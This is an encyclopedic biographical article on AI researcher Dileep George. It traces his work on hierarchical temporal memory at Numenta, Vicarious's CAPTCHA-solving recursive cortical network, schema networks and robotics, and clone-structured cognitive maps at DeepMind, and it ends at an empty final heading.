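# Dileep George: his career at Numenta, Vicarious, Google DeepMind and Astera

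## From electrical engineering to a model of the cortex: IIT Bombay, Stanford and Numenta

Dileep George is an engineer and researcher who has spent two decades trying to build artificial intelligence based on principles of the brain. He co-founded the start-ups Numenta in 2005 and Vicarious in 2010. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, and George joined Alphabet's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He left in February 2026 for the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation, where he is Head of AI Research, according to Astera's *Dileep George*.

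George received his B.Tech in electrical engineering from IIT Bombay in 1998, according to the institute's alumni profile, *Dr. Dileep George*. He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in the same subject at Stanford, where his adviser was Bernard Widrow, who had built some of the earliest trainable neural networks around 1960. George recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dileep George* (2020) that he started thinking about brains at Stanford, after a talk by Krishna Shenoy on brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect neurons directly to machines. Wikipedia gives 2006 as the year of his PhD, but his thesis, *How the brain might work* (2008), is dated September 2008, more than three years after Numenta was founded.

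Numenta grew out of the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in Menlo Park, where George was a research fellow, according to Rise of AI's *Dileep George P.h.D*. The institute belonged to Jeff Hawkins, a founder of the handheld-computer maker Palm who had turned to brain theory. George remembers a Redwood workshop where someone asked a panel what an undergraduate should study to understand the brain, and most of the panelists answered electrical engineering.

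### The ideas George started from

Hawkins studied the neocortex (cortex for short), the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans, the cortex makes up about three quarters of the brain's volume and is central to perception, thought and behaviour (Ferrier, 2014, *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm*). Its structure is fairly regular throughout despite the variety of those tasks, although Ferrier also cites contrary findings. Hawkins took this regularity as a hint that the whole cortex runs one general learning procedure, which an engineer might copy.

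George added two ideas from statistics. The first, a generative model, describes how data arise from hidden causes. For example, a chair at a certain angle produces certain edges, and the edges produce certain pixels. One can run the model forwards to produce images, or work backwards from an image to its probable cause. The second idea, Bayesian inference, is the rule for working backwards. It multiplies the prior probability of each hidden cause by how well that cause accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

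George's own example on the podcast is a burglar alarm. A homeowner at the office learns that the alarm has gone off and suspects a burglar. On the drive home, the owner hears on the radio that there was an earthquake nearby, which could also have set off the alarm. A burglary now seems less likely, even though nobody has checked the house. George thinks the cortex constantly does something similar, projecting expectations onto the world and settling on the best explanation of its sensory input.

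### The 2005 model of recognition

When a person turns a cup in their hand, the image on the retina keeps changing, but the person still sees one cup. Vision researchers call this stability invariance, and how the brain achieves it was an open question. In *A hierarchical Bayesian model of invariant pattern recognition in the visual cortex*, George and Hawkins (2005) proposed that the brain relies on timing. Images that follow one another closely usually come from the same object, so a system shown moving objects can learn which images belong together. They had set out the mechanism in an earlier technical report, *Invariant Pattern Recognition using Bayesian Inference on Hierarchical Sequences*.

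The model is a stack of regions. Each bottom region receives only a small patch of the image. It learns from moving pictures which sequences of patterns occur most often in that patch, such as a vertical line sliding to the right or a corner drifting upwards. When part of a familiar sequence appears, the region passes up the name of the sequence but not which frame is showing. The region above receives names from several neighbouring patches at once. It learns which names tend to arrive together, treats each frequent combination as a single object, and learns the sequences in which those objects occur. Higher levels therefore cover more of the image and change more slowly. This gives the model invariance, meaning that one name at the top can stay the same while the pixels at the bottom keep changing.

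This arrangement also affects data efficiency, or how few training examples a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Tables and chairs both have corners, for example, and what a low region learns about how corners move applies to every object that has them, so the system does not have to learn each new object from scratch.

Information travels downwards as well. Take three levels of causes, with X at the top, Y in the middle and Z at the bottom. The top region predicts its next state from its present one. The middle region predicts its own next state like this:

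P(Y next) = Σⱼ P(Y next | X next = j, Y now) × P(X next = j | X now)

The first factor is what the middle region has learned about sequences, with one set for each possible cause above it. The second is the top region's latest prediction, which the top region must send down. When evidence arrives from below, the middle region multiplies it by its expectation and keeps the most probable state.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a region sees a moving corner that could belong to a table (cause A) or a chair (cause B), and the evidence from below favours the table by 0.6 to 0.4. The region above has been tracking something that looks like a chair, so it sends down priors of 0.2 for the table and 0.8 for the chair. Multiplying the evidence by the priors gives 0.12 for the table and 0.32 for the chair. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 0.27 and 0.73, so the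 context makes the chair more likely despite the local evidence. With equal priors, the result would have stayed at 0.6 to 0.4.

For the test, George and Hawkins used line drawings of 32 by 32 pixels in 91 categories. Bottom regions each received a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and sorted their inputs into 13 groups, such as all positions of a vertical line. Each middle region took in the outputs of 16 bottom regions, and a single top region counted the votes of 16 middle ones. The system trained on two drawings from each category, which the program moved around to make short films. During the films, the top level sent the correct category to the middle level, so the training was partly supervised.

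The system then recognised every drawing it had trained on. For new drawings, some of which colleagues had made with a computer mouse, George and Hawkins allowed up to 12 small shifts of the image to imitate eye movements. They showed examples that the system got right despite changes in position, size and shape, and others it got wrong, but gave no overall accuracy rate. In another trial, they gradually distorted a drawing from one category into one from another. The system identified the first category at the start and the second at the end, but in between it mistook the drawing for various unrelated things.

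This is modest evidence. A perfect score on training images is a poor guide to performance on new ones, and "two examples" somewhat understates the training data, since each drawing supplied many frames of film. More important, the simulation left out the order of patterns within a sequence and all feedback from higher levels. In the example of the table and the chair, every prior was equal. George and Hawkins argued that the full theory could only do better, which is plausible, but the simulation did not test the downward flow of context, the most distinctive part of their theory.

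### Numenta and the release of 2007

In *On Intelligence* (2004), a book for general readers written with Sandra Blakeslee, Hawkins had argued that the cortex stores sequences in a hierarchy and uses them to predict its input. The book contained a good deal of anatomy and no mathematics. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) recounts how George saw that the theory had a natural Bayesian form. He and Hawkins named the result hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The Bayesian form made software possible, because the general idea that the cortex predicts is hard to program, whereas a table of transition probabilities and a rule for combining messages between regions are fairly easy.

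Hawkins, his long-time business partner Donna Dubinsky and George founded Numenta on 4 February 2005 to develop the idea, according to Wikipedia's *Numenta*. George was still a graduate student. He became the company's chief technology officer.

In 2007 Numenta released a software platform, NuPIC, with white papers explaining how it worked. *A respectful critique of the Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) concept* (2007), a blog post by an admirer of the work, was one of the closest outside readings. It describes the demonstration program, which again learned black-and-white line drawings, including letters and coffee cups. A bottom-level unit looking at 4 by 4 pixels first recorded every distinct pattern it met. There are 65,536 possible patterns of that size, but the drawings were so clean that only 150 appeared. The unit then counted, in a 150-by-150 table, how often each pattern directly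 followed another. Finally, it used the table to group patterns that often followed each other, and each group became one "cause" that the unit could pass to the level above.

The blogger thought the grouping ingenious but doubted that the method would work on real data. Curves, grey tones, dirt and rotation in depth would increase the number of distinct patterns, perhaps exponentially, and the unit had to collect its patterns before it could start relating them. The blogger was also puzzled that the method needed films, since a learner should be able to learn something from still pictures of animals. The demonstration could not resolve these doubts, because it used the same kind of clean drawing as the Redwood simulation. The blogger acknowledged that this was a first prototype and that none of the objections was fatal.

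Numenta conceded related limits in May 2007. The released version recognised an object from a single snapshot. It used time only during training, and even then looked back just one step. Commercial use came slowly. The first HTM product that customers could buy, Vitamin D's video-surveillance software, left its trial phase in February 2010.

### From equations to cortical layers

George and Hawkins returned to biology in their 2009 paper. Other researchers had already suggested that the cortex performs Bayesian inference, but mostly without saying which cells do which part of the calculation. George and Hawkins wrote out the calculation for HTM and then looked for a cortical circuit that could carry it out.

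The basic unit of HTM is a node, which stores coincidence patterns and Markov chains. Coincidence patterns record which sequences occur together in the nodes below. Markov chains, sequences in which the next item depends only on the present one, record the order in which coincidence patterns tend to follow each other. This makes HTM a full generative model. Choosing a pattern at the top activates particular chains in the nodes below, each chain produces its own patterns step by step, and the process repeats down to the input.

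Recognition runs the other way, through belief propagation, a method in which neighbouring nodes exchange probabilities until evidence from any part of the network has reached the rest. A node goes through four steps:

1. It rates each coincidence pattern by multiplying the probabilities its child nodes have sent for the sequences in that pattern. If one child sends 0.5 and the other 0.6, the pattern scores 0.3.
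2. It combines these scores over time to judge which of its Markov chains is under way, and sends the answer up.
3. It brings in the message from its parent and works out its belief in each pattern.
4. It turns those beliefs into expectations about its children's sequences and sends them down.

George and Hawkins then assigned the steps to the layers of the cortex. In their proposal, the star-shaped cells of layer 4, where most input from below arrives, do the multiplication in the first step. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 track sequences, and their long sideways connections store what follows what. Layer 1 carries feedback from higher regions to any cell that uses it, and cells in layer 6 help prepare the messages for the regions below.

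Much of this agrees with known anatomy, but George and Hawkins had arranged their model cells to match the anatomy, so the agreement supports the model less than it seems to. They acknowledged that other arrangements would satisfy the same equations. They also called their account of layer 4 a dramatic simplification, since it leaves out a very large number of synapses and some cortical areas hardly have a layer 4. The model's predictions are a better test. One is that layers 2 and 3 contain two classes of sequence cell, only one of which connects with feedback fibres in layer 1. George and Hawkins had no data for or against this prediction.

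They also used the circuit to simulate subjective contours, such as the faint edges people see across the blank space between three black discs that each lack a wedge. In the simulation, a high-level belief that a shape is present travels down and supports an edge where the input has none. George pointed out on the podcast that real neurons respond to such edges, but later than to real ones, as one would expect if the signal comes from higher levels. The simulation therefore demonstrated feedback, which the early simulation had lacked, though on an illusion and not on a difficult recognition task.

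George and Hawkins reported that a node need not store every possible pattern. A fixed number picked at random was enough, provided that several could be active at once, but they had no good rule for choosing the number. They listed successes with grey-scale images, identifying speakers by voice, and motion-capture data. Outside groups had tried HTM on image retrieval and the security of power systems.

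### Leaving Numenta

In May 2010 Numenta's website listed George as on extended personal leave. A blogger who followed the company reported in *Dileep George leaving Numenta* (2010) that, according to George's own site, he wanted to form a new company that would concentrate more on applications of HTM. George told a reader of the blog, who posted his reply, that he had agonised over the decision, that "everything is friendly between me and the team", and that Hawkins and Dubinsky had supported him. By November his departure was permanent.

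Ten years later, on the podcast, he described a disagreement with Hawkins from that period. George did not want to rule out a learning algorithm for failing a current standard of biological plausibility, because neuroscientists were still discovering new mechanisms. He was stricter about inference, because experimenters can time a response and trace its route through the brain but know much less about how connections change. He did not give the disagreement as his reason for leaving, and nothing he said in 2010 suggests that it was.

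George and Numenta did go in different directions afterwards. In autumn 2010 George discussed the limits of HTM on his blog. He told one reader that the brain probably has several hierarchies that communicate with one another, and another that recognising both objects and actions would take two separate HTM networks (*Jeff Hawkins speech on November 12*, 2010). That November Numenta published new algorithms that followed biology more closely, down to the dendrites and synapses of single cells. It also set computer vision aside for the time being to work on problems such as predicting web clicks and detecting credit-card fraud, while George's new company started with vision.

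## Vicarious: a start-up built on brain-inspired vision

George founded Vicarious in 2010 with D. Scott Phoenix, who had run the touchscreen-analytics company Frogmetrics. Phoenix became chief executive and did most of the talking about money and products. George concentrated on the science and was lead author of the company's best-known paper. They planned to borrow selectively from the brain rather than copy the cortex cell by cell. Phoenix told VentureBeat (2017) that this was like an aircraft designer borrowing low weight and wing shape from birds but leaving out the feathers.

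The founders wanted a lot of time to develop AI, and they registered Vicarious as a flexible-purpose corporation, a Californian legal form that lets a company put a benefit to society ahead of profit. Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*.

### The investors

Phoenix had been entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, the venture-capital firm where Peter Thiel was a partner. Founders Fund led Vicarious's first institutional round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also took part (The Next Web, 2012). In August 2012, Moskovitz's investment firm led a $15 million round, and he joined the board (Good Ventures, 2012).

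Vicarious became famous through its March 2014 funding round. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher contributed to the $40 million total, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014). The venture firm Formation 8 led the round, according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014). Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round in 2017.

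People often say that Vicarious raised $250 million in total, and the company claimed "over $250M" on its website, in *Intelligent automation shouldn't be a dream*. The rounds with known amounts add up to about half of that. Wellfound's *Vicarious AI Funding Information* lists rounds of $5 million, $15 million, $40 million, $12 million and $50 million, a total of $122 million. Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* gave the same total in December 2017. The rest would have had to come later, but Wellfound lists no later investment before the company was sold. Private companies sometimes keep investments quiet, so the larger figure may be right, but there is no public record of the remaining money.

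Musk said he had not invested for the money. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" in AI, as Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk*. He gave the same reason for his earlier stake in DeepMind. In the CNBC interview he also mentioned the *Terminator* films and warned of "some scary outcomes" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Musk invested to watch a technology he thought dangerous, so his investment is weak evidence that he expected George's approach to beat the alternatives.

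### The CAPTCHA announcement of 2013

In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted text that websites used for distinguishing people from programs. Vicarious (2013) claimed success rates of up to 90% on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others, with "relatively minuscule amounts of data and computing power". The company released a video but no paper. George told Scientific American that publishing was "very constraining" because it made researchers think one year ahead at a time. Phoenix added that they did not want to give spammers ideas.

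Researchers at Stanford had suggested that a CAPTCHA scheme is broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles, as The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013) explained. A spammer's program can try many thousands of times, so even a 1% success rate yields plenty of fake accounts.

It was less clear what the 90% measured. The chart Vicarious gave to the press showed accuracy per character. A program that reads each character correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets a string of eight right only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). But George said that 90% was the pass rate on 10,000 puzzles downloaded from Google's reCAPTCHA.

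He was answering Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), then at New York University. LeCun had called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". A thread on Numenta's mailing list, also titled *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013), preserves the exchange. LeCun argued that only spammers and security researchers care about CAPTCHAs, and that anyone can succeed on a dataset of their own making. He wrote that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that deep learning could already do it with decent accuracy. He added that separating and reading joined characters was not new, and linked to a demonstration of a 20-year-old system.

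George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general. He offered the 10,000 puzzles for download and pointed out that the letters in LeCun's demonstration were well separated. He also said that the system recognised objects in images, and promised results on standard benchmarks.

Others were also unconvinced. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received about 50 claims to have beaten it. A journalist at Gizmodo sent the founders three puzzles over Skype. The software immediately solved one from PayPal but failed on one with Cyrillic letters, which it had not been trained on, and one with a chessboard pattern. Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* called the whole thing a stunt.

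LeCun was right about the evidence, because outsiders could download the puzzles but not the program, so they could not check the result. His complaint that the task was uninteresting is weaker. Designers of CAPTCHAs choose distortions that people can read and software cannot, so the puzzles are a reasonable test of what software lacks, whatever their commercial value.

### How the recursive cortical network works

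George and eleven colleagues published the method in *Science* in October 2017 as *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Their recursive cortical network (RCN) is a generative model, like HTM, but has much more built-in knowledge about objects. In *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), Vicarious called this knowledge "scaffolding" and assumed that evolution had given the cortex something similar. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli traced each part of the design to a finding about the brain.

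RCN models contours and surfaces separately. One part of the network represents an object's outline, and another divides its surface into small patches and assumes that neighbouring patches look alike unless a contour runs between them. People can recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, and George and his colleagues took this as a sign that the brain also separates shape from appearance. Keeping the two separate means that a system that has learned a letter's outline does not need new examples for every colour or texture.

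The outline is a hierarchy of parts. Short pieces of edge form corners and curves, and these form a whole letter. Each part can move a little, so a slightly squashed "A" still counts as an "A". HTM and the convolutional networks common in computer vision tolerate such shifts in a similar way, by treating a feature as present if it appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood. George and colleagues saw this as a flaw because, if every part can move independently, the strokes of a letter can drift apart and the system will still accept the result.

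Lateral links solve this problem by coordinating neighbouring parts. When one piece of a stroke shifts, the next piece has to shift roughly the same way, so the stroke can bend but not break. The right link depends on context, because the same short edge may belong to a straight line in one letter and a curve in another. RCN therefore keeps a separate copy of the links for each higher-level feature that uses them. George later applied the same idea to sequences, using several copies of one element for different contexts.

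RCN uses both upward and downward messages to read a crowded string. Suppose a "u" stands so close to an "n" that they touch. The right-hand stroke of the "u" and the whole of the "n" may look like an "m", so an upward pass through the network will produce "m" as a candidate. But an "m" leaves the rest of the "u" unexplained. The downward pass checks the candidates against the strokes in the image and selects "un" because it accounts for all of them. This is the same reasoning as in George's burglar alarm example. It lets RCN find and separate the letters in one calculation, without having to cut the string into letters first.

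RCN passes messages by belief propagation, which George had also used in HTM. But RCN has many loops, and no efficient algorithm guarantees even an approximately correct answer in such a network. George and colleagues had to choose the order of the messages carefully, and found that the timing of activity in the visual cortex was a useful guide.

### What the *Science* paper found

For reCAPTCHA, the researchers trained RCN on five clean, undistorted examples of each character. With one model for all styles, it solved these shares of the puzzles:

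| CAPTCHA type | Solved by RCN |
| --- | --- |
| reCAPTCHA | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

All four are far above the 1% threshold, although people solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017). Vicarious reached up to 90% when it tuned a model to a single style. These results largely support the 2013 claim, but the headline number was for the most favourable case.

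The comparison with neural networks was the more important result for George. He and his colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by Simanaitis Says (2017), that an earlier deep-learning system had needed millions of labelled examples for a single CAPTCHA style. They estimated that a comparable network's training set was about 50,000 times the size of theirs. Such a network also did badly when the researchers changed the spacing between letters, which hardly affected RCN. On a benchmark of text in photographs, RCN beat deep networks while using 300 times less training data.

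Five examples per letter is a fair count of what RCN saw, but these ratios leave out everything its designers built in about contours, surfaces and objects. Labelled CAPTCHAs can also be produced with almost no effort. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks that trained on artificial CAPTCHAs from a generating program and broke the real styles with high accuracy and speed. RCN's ability to learn from few examples was therefore of little use to a spammer. But those networks were brittle too, and became more robust only when the researchers improved the generating program. That supports George's broader point that a good model of how the images arise matters more than the number of examples.

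The paper left LeCun's challenge about photographs mostly unanswered. He had named ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the right kind of benchmark. The datasets Vicarious listed for the paper were four sets of CAPTCHAs and several versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some with added noise or with parts covered up. RCN coped with unfamiliar noise much better than a convolutional network did. But letters are nearly all outline, which suits a model that gives priority to outlines. A dog in long grass suits it less, since fur and grass have few clean contours and the dog changes shape as it moves. George and colleagues later showed RCN parsing a real-world image, but one example is not enough to measure an error rate. They accepted that a single model for many visual tasks might perform worse than specialised ones in the short term, but bet that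 it would eventually do better because it would need less data and generalise better.

### Schema Networks: transfer between video games

A system cannot predict the results of its actions from vision alone. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper George co-wrote, addressed this problem using Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take, could play such games well but often failed after small changes to the layout.

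A Schema Network learns the rules of the game instead. It describes the screen as a list of objects with attributes that are either on or off, such as a position or a colour. A schema is a small rule of cause and effect:

schema = AND(conditions now, action if any)

attribute at the next step = OR(every schema that predicts it, no change)

The OR lets the network represent several possible causes of one event separately. To plan, the network searches forward for the earliest reward that seems reachable, treats that reward as having occurred, and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. It then checks which penalties can be avoided along the way.

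Kansky and colleagues trained the system on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout and tested it on new variants with no further training. The rival was A3C, a leading deep reinforcement-learning method, which had 200,000 frames of the standard game and received the same information about objects. The average scores per game were:

| Variant | Schema Networks | A3C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
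| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Target that moves when hit | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Juggling three balls | −0.1 | −17.5 |

The scoring even favoured A3C, since Kansky and colleagues averaged its best two training attempts out of five but counted all five of their own, so the gap is convincing for these games. But the researchers supplied the objects and their parts, so the system did not have to find them in an image. The games also had no randomness, and the learning method could not handle data in which the same situation leads to different results, which real cameras and objects often produce.

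### Concepts as programs

Vicarious combined the two lines of work in *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2019), on which George was a senior author. The goal was a robot that could understand a task from "before" and "after" pictures, much as people follow furniture-assembly diagrams. A robot that imitates a demonstration tends to fail when the objects or the background change. If it grasped the concept, such as "put the red things on the right", it could apply it to any set of objects.

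The researchers treated a concept as a short program for an imaginary computer. Its instructions include looking at a place, attending to objects of one colour, grabbing an object, moving it until it hits something, and imagining an object that is not there. A vision system similar to RCN finds the objects, and a model of their movements similar to a Schema Network predicts collisions. To learn a concept, the system searches for a program that turns each "before" picture into its "after" picture. It uses the programs it has already found to estimate which instructions are likely to follow one another, so learning easy concepts makes harder ones quicker to learn.

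Some of the system's solutions were ingenious. One task was to move the central object to the edge and put a second object in its old place. The system had no instruction for remembering a place, but it learned to keep its gaze on that spot and bring the second object there. To arrange small discs in a ring, it imagined a large circle and pushed the discs against it.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the system on 546 concepts. It learned 535 of them when it could try up to 3 million programs for each, and 526 when it could try up to half a million. Robots then carried out some of the concepts with real objects, for example by sorting lemons from limes.

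The 98% success rate mainly measures how well the search works. The researchers had written a program by hand for every concept, with between 4 and 23 instructions, so they knew that each had a solution on their computer. They had also used concepts of this kind to design its instruction set. The best results depended on a teacher who pointed to the right place in the picture. All the tasks took place on a tabletop, where objects slide and stop when they collide. Vicarious' *A Thought is a Program* (2019) left three-dimensional objects and gravity for future work. The transfer from diagrams to robots is still an achievement, because the robots needed no demonstration of the physical task.

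### Robots by the piece

By 2017 Vicarious had about 50 employees and presented itself as a maker of robot software. In December of that year, it was about to begin field tests with customers, according to Axios. It later sold complete robotic lines for packing and handling goods, especially for kitting, which means collecting different items into one package.

Kitting is hard to automate because the contents of the kits keep changing. Most manufacturers change their products every year or season, but an ordinary industrial robot is priced on the assumption that it will be used for 17.5 years. Vicarious therefore rented out its robots on short subscriptions and charged by the number of parts they handled. Phoenix told PYMNTS that buying a robot was like buying a computer in 1965, when a customer waited a year for a custom-built machine that could do only one thing.

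One customer was Pitney Bowes, a shipping and mailing company. The robots there picked items from unsorted bins and handled about 15 new products and 200 kit configurations a month, and the cost per unit fell by about 35% in a few months, according to Vicarious' case study. Another customer was Case Mason, which packed cosmetics boxes for the retailer Sephora. Vicarious (2021) reported more than 500,000 kits, with kitting costs down 25% and labour hours down 80%. These are the seller's own figures, and they do not show how much of the work depended on George's research. In the Pitney Bowes study, Vicarious credits "proprietary machine vision and AI algorithms" without naming RCN or the concept learner.

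The founders still aimed to build human-level AI. The company's roadmap put industrial applications first and general-purpose robots second, as steps towards that goal. Vicarious was still selling industrial applications when Alphabet bought it in 2022.

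## The sale to Alphabet, research at Google DeepMind and the move to Astera

In April 2022 Intrinsic, an industrial-robotics company owned by Alphabet, announced that it had agreed to buy "the business of Vicarious". Phoenix went to Intrinsic with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George took a smaller team of researchers to DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called the deal "slightly strange" because it split a long-standing AI lab in two.

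The split followed the way the founders had always divided the work. Phoenix became chief product and revenue officer at Intrinsic, which wanted the combined team to build software that makes industrial robots easier to program. Intrinsic has since moved from Alphabet's group of experimental companies into Google itself. George writes on his website that the research team joined DeepMind "to accelerate progress toward AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can. The companies did not disclose the price, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), so outsiders cannot tell whether Vicarious's investors made money.

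Descriptions of George's position at DeepMind differ. One from 2022 calls him a research scientist, while IIT Bombay calls him Director of Research. His own website lists "AGI Research at DeepMind" without giving a title. A promotion would explain the difference, but none of these descriptions mentions one.

### Places that look alike

George's best-documented line of research at DeepMind had started at Vicarious, with a problem in navigation. Someone who steps out of a hotel lift may see the same carpet and row of doors on every floor. To know where they are, they have to remember which button they pressed or walk until they reach something distinctive. Researchers call an observation aliased when it matches several places.

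Animals face this problem all the time, since no sense gives them their coordinates. They still form cognitive maps, which are internal models of how places connect. The hippocampus, a deep brain structure also central to memory, plays a large part in this. In April 2021, a year before the sale, George, Rikhye and colleagues published *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, which proposed a way to learn such maps. Their clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a sequence model that keeps several hidden copies, or clones, of each observation, one for each context.

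If a model learns from two equally frequent sequences, A-B-C and D-B-E, a single state for B can't record whether A or D came before, so after B the model predicts C and E at 50% each. With two clones of B, B₁ follows A and leads to C, and B₂ follows D and leads to E. The model then predicts C with certainty after A-B and E with certainty after D-B.

The clones also preserve uncertainty about earlier items. If the first item was blurred and the evidence favours A over D by 0.8 to 0.2, the model gives B₁ a probability of 0.8 and B₂ 0.2, so it predicts C with 80% probability.

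Remembering the last two observations would also solve this small example, but two routes through a building may share a long corridor, and the memory would then have to cover all of it. Storing long sequences whole does not help much, because a wandering agent rarely repeats one exactly. With clones, each position in the corridor can have one copy for each route, and the copies pass the context along one step at a time. Clones can also merge. If A-B-C and F-B-C both occur, one clone of B is enough, because what follows is the same in both cases.

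### The model and how it learns

A CSCG is a restricted hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which unseen states follow one another and produce the observations. The restriction is that each hidden state can produce only one observation. Write x for the observations, a for the agent's actions and z for the clones. The probability of a whole experience is then:

P(x₁…x_N, a₁…a_N₋₁) = Σ P(z₁) × ∏ P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

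The sum runs over every path of clones that fits the observations, and the product runs over every step along each path. The researchers fix which clones belong to which observation, so the model only has to learn the transitions, that is, how likely each clone is to lead to each other clone by each action.

Learning uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current transition probabilities to estimate how likely each clone was to be active at each step, given everything before and after it. The second counts the transitions again, weighting them by those likelihoods. After many rounds, clones that began with arbitrary connections come to represent separate contexts. The model receives the actions only as numbers, with no information that action 0 means "north" or that space has two dimensions.

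Messages in this model pass along a single chain, so belief propagation gives the exact answer, which it does not do in Vicarious's vision model. The program uses the same messages to plan. It fixes the current clone and the goal, sends messages forward until they reach the goal, and then works backwards to find the actions that lead there. If something blocks one of those actions, the program plans again from the new position.

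### What the 2021 experiments found

George and his colleagues tested the model in simulated grid worlds. One was a room with 48 locations but only four colours, so each colour appeared in many places. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the CSCG had recovered the room's layout.

An empty room is harder to learn because only the places near the walls look distinctive. The model still learned an empty room of 6 by 8 locations perfectly. In a room of 9 by 11 locations, it got the edges right but could not tell some of the middle locations apart.

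Another experiment used two rooms that shared a section. The agent explored each room separately for 10,000 steps. The CSCG joined the two experiences into one map at the shared section, so it could plan routes between places the agent had never visited on the same trip. To make this harder, the researchers had put an exact copy of the shared section elsewhere in the first room, but the model kept the copy separate and in its correct place.

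The researchers then moved the agent to a room with a familiar layout but different observations. They kept the learned transitions and let the model relearn only which observation belonged to which clone. After the agent took a short walk along the edge, the model found the shortest way back through locations the agent had not visited. This worked because the researchers had given the two rooms the same layout. A real animal would first have to work out which of its old maps, if any, fits a new place.

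CSCG can also find larger units. In a maze of 16 rooms, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks grouped the learned clones, and no group spanned more than one room. Running the algorithm again on those groups recovered the four blocks of rooms from which the researchers had built the maze. A planner can use such a hierarchy to choose a rough route before working out the individual steps.

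These results are good evidence that clones can solve the aliasing problem, but they show little data efficiency. A walk of 50,000 steps is about a thousand steps for each of the 48 locations, whereas Vicarious had trained its CAPTCHA reader on five examples per character. The model needs less data when it reuses a map. When it kept the transitions it had already learned, it had fully learned the new room once the agent had visited every location at least once.

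### Cells that respond to places

The 2021 paper also compared clones with cells in the hippocampus. Rats have place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, known as the cell's place field. When rats repeatedly run a figure of eight, some place cells on the shared stretch fire only before a left turn and others only before a right turn. When rats run four laps for a reward, some respond most strongly on one particular lap. A CSCG trained on similar sequences developed clones that behaved in both ways, although nothing in its input marked where a lap ended.

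*Space is a latent sequence*, by Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, extended the comparison to a much wider set of experiments. The paper appeared in December 2022, after George, its last author, had moved to DeepMind. By then the researchers called the model a clone-structured causal graph. They proposed that the hippocampus learns sequences rather than representing space as such, and that something that looks like a map of space results.

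The proposal can account for the results of a classic 1996 experiment, in which researchers let rats get used to a square room and then stretched it into a rectangle. Some place fields split in two, with the left part active when the rat ran rightwards and the right part when it ran leftwards. The split makes sense if a cell marks a sequence, such as "a wall, then several steps across empty floor", rather than a point in space, because in the stretched room the sequence ends at a different point depending on which wall the rat started from. The CSCG reproduced both the split and its dependence on direction. A well-known rival, in which cells measure their distance from the walls, explains the split but not its dependence on direction.

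Raju and colleagues also used the model to address a puzzle from 2021. Rats ran through four connected rooms while researchers locked some of the doors. The rats changed their routes but their place fields stayed the same, and the experimenters concluded that place cells do not encode how places connect. Raju and colleagues replied that the links between cells could encode these connections, while each cell's activity gives only the present location. In their simulation, the planned routes changed and the place fields stayed the same. However, they had altered the model's transitions by hand to match the locked doors, so the simulation does not explain how a rat learns that a door is locked.

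The model failed to match rats in one comparison. In two identical rooms facing the same way, rats' place fields repeat from one room to the other, and so did the model's. When experimenters turned one of the rooms by 180 degrees, the repetition disappeared in rats but persisted in the CSCG. Raju and colleagues could remove it by retraining the model with an asymmetric connection between the rooms, or by adding a head-direction signal. The second remedy is reasonable because rats have cells that signal head direction, but it means that sequences of views and movements alone were not enough in this case.

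One mechanism reproduces an impressive number of findings, including some that seem unrelated. But the researchers knew almost all of these findings beforehand and mostly compared general patterns, not exact firing rates. They also made new predictions. One, which an experiment with rats could disprove, is that place fields should be larger on a chequerboard floor than on a random pattern, because the chequerboard keeps repeating the same context.

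### Clones and transformers

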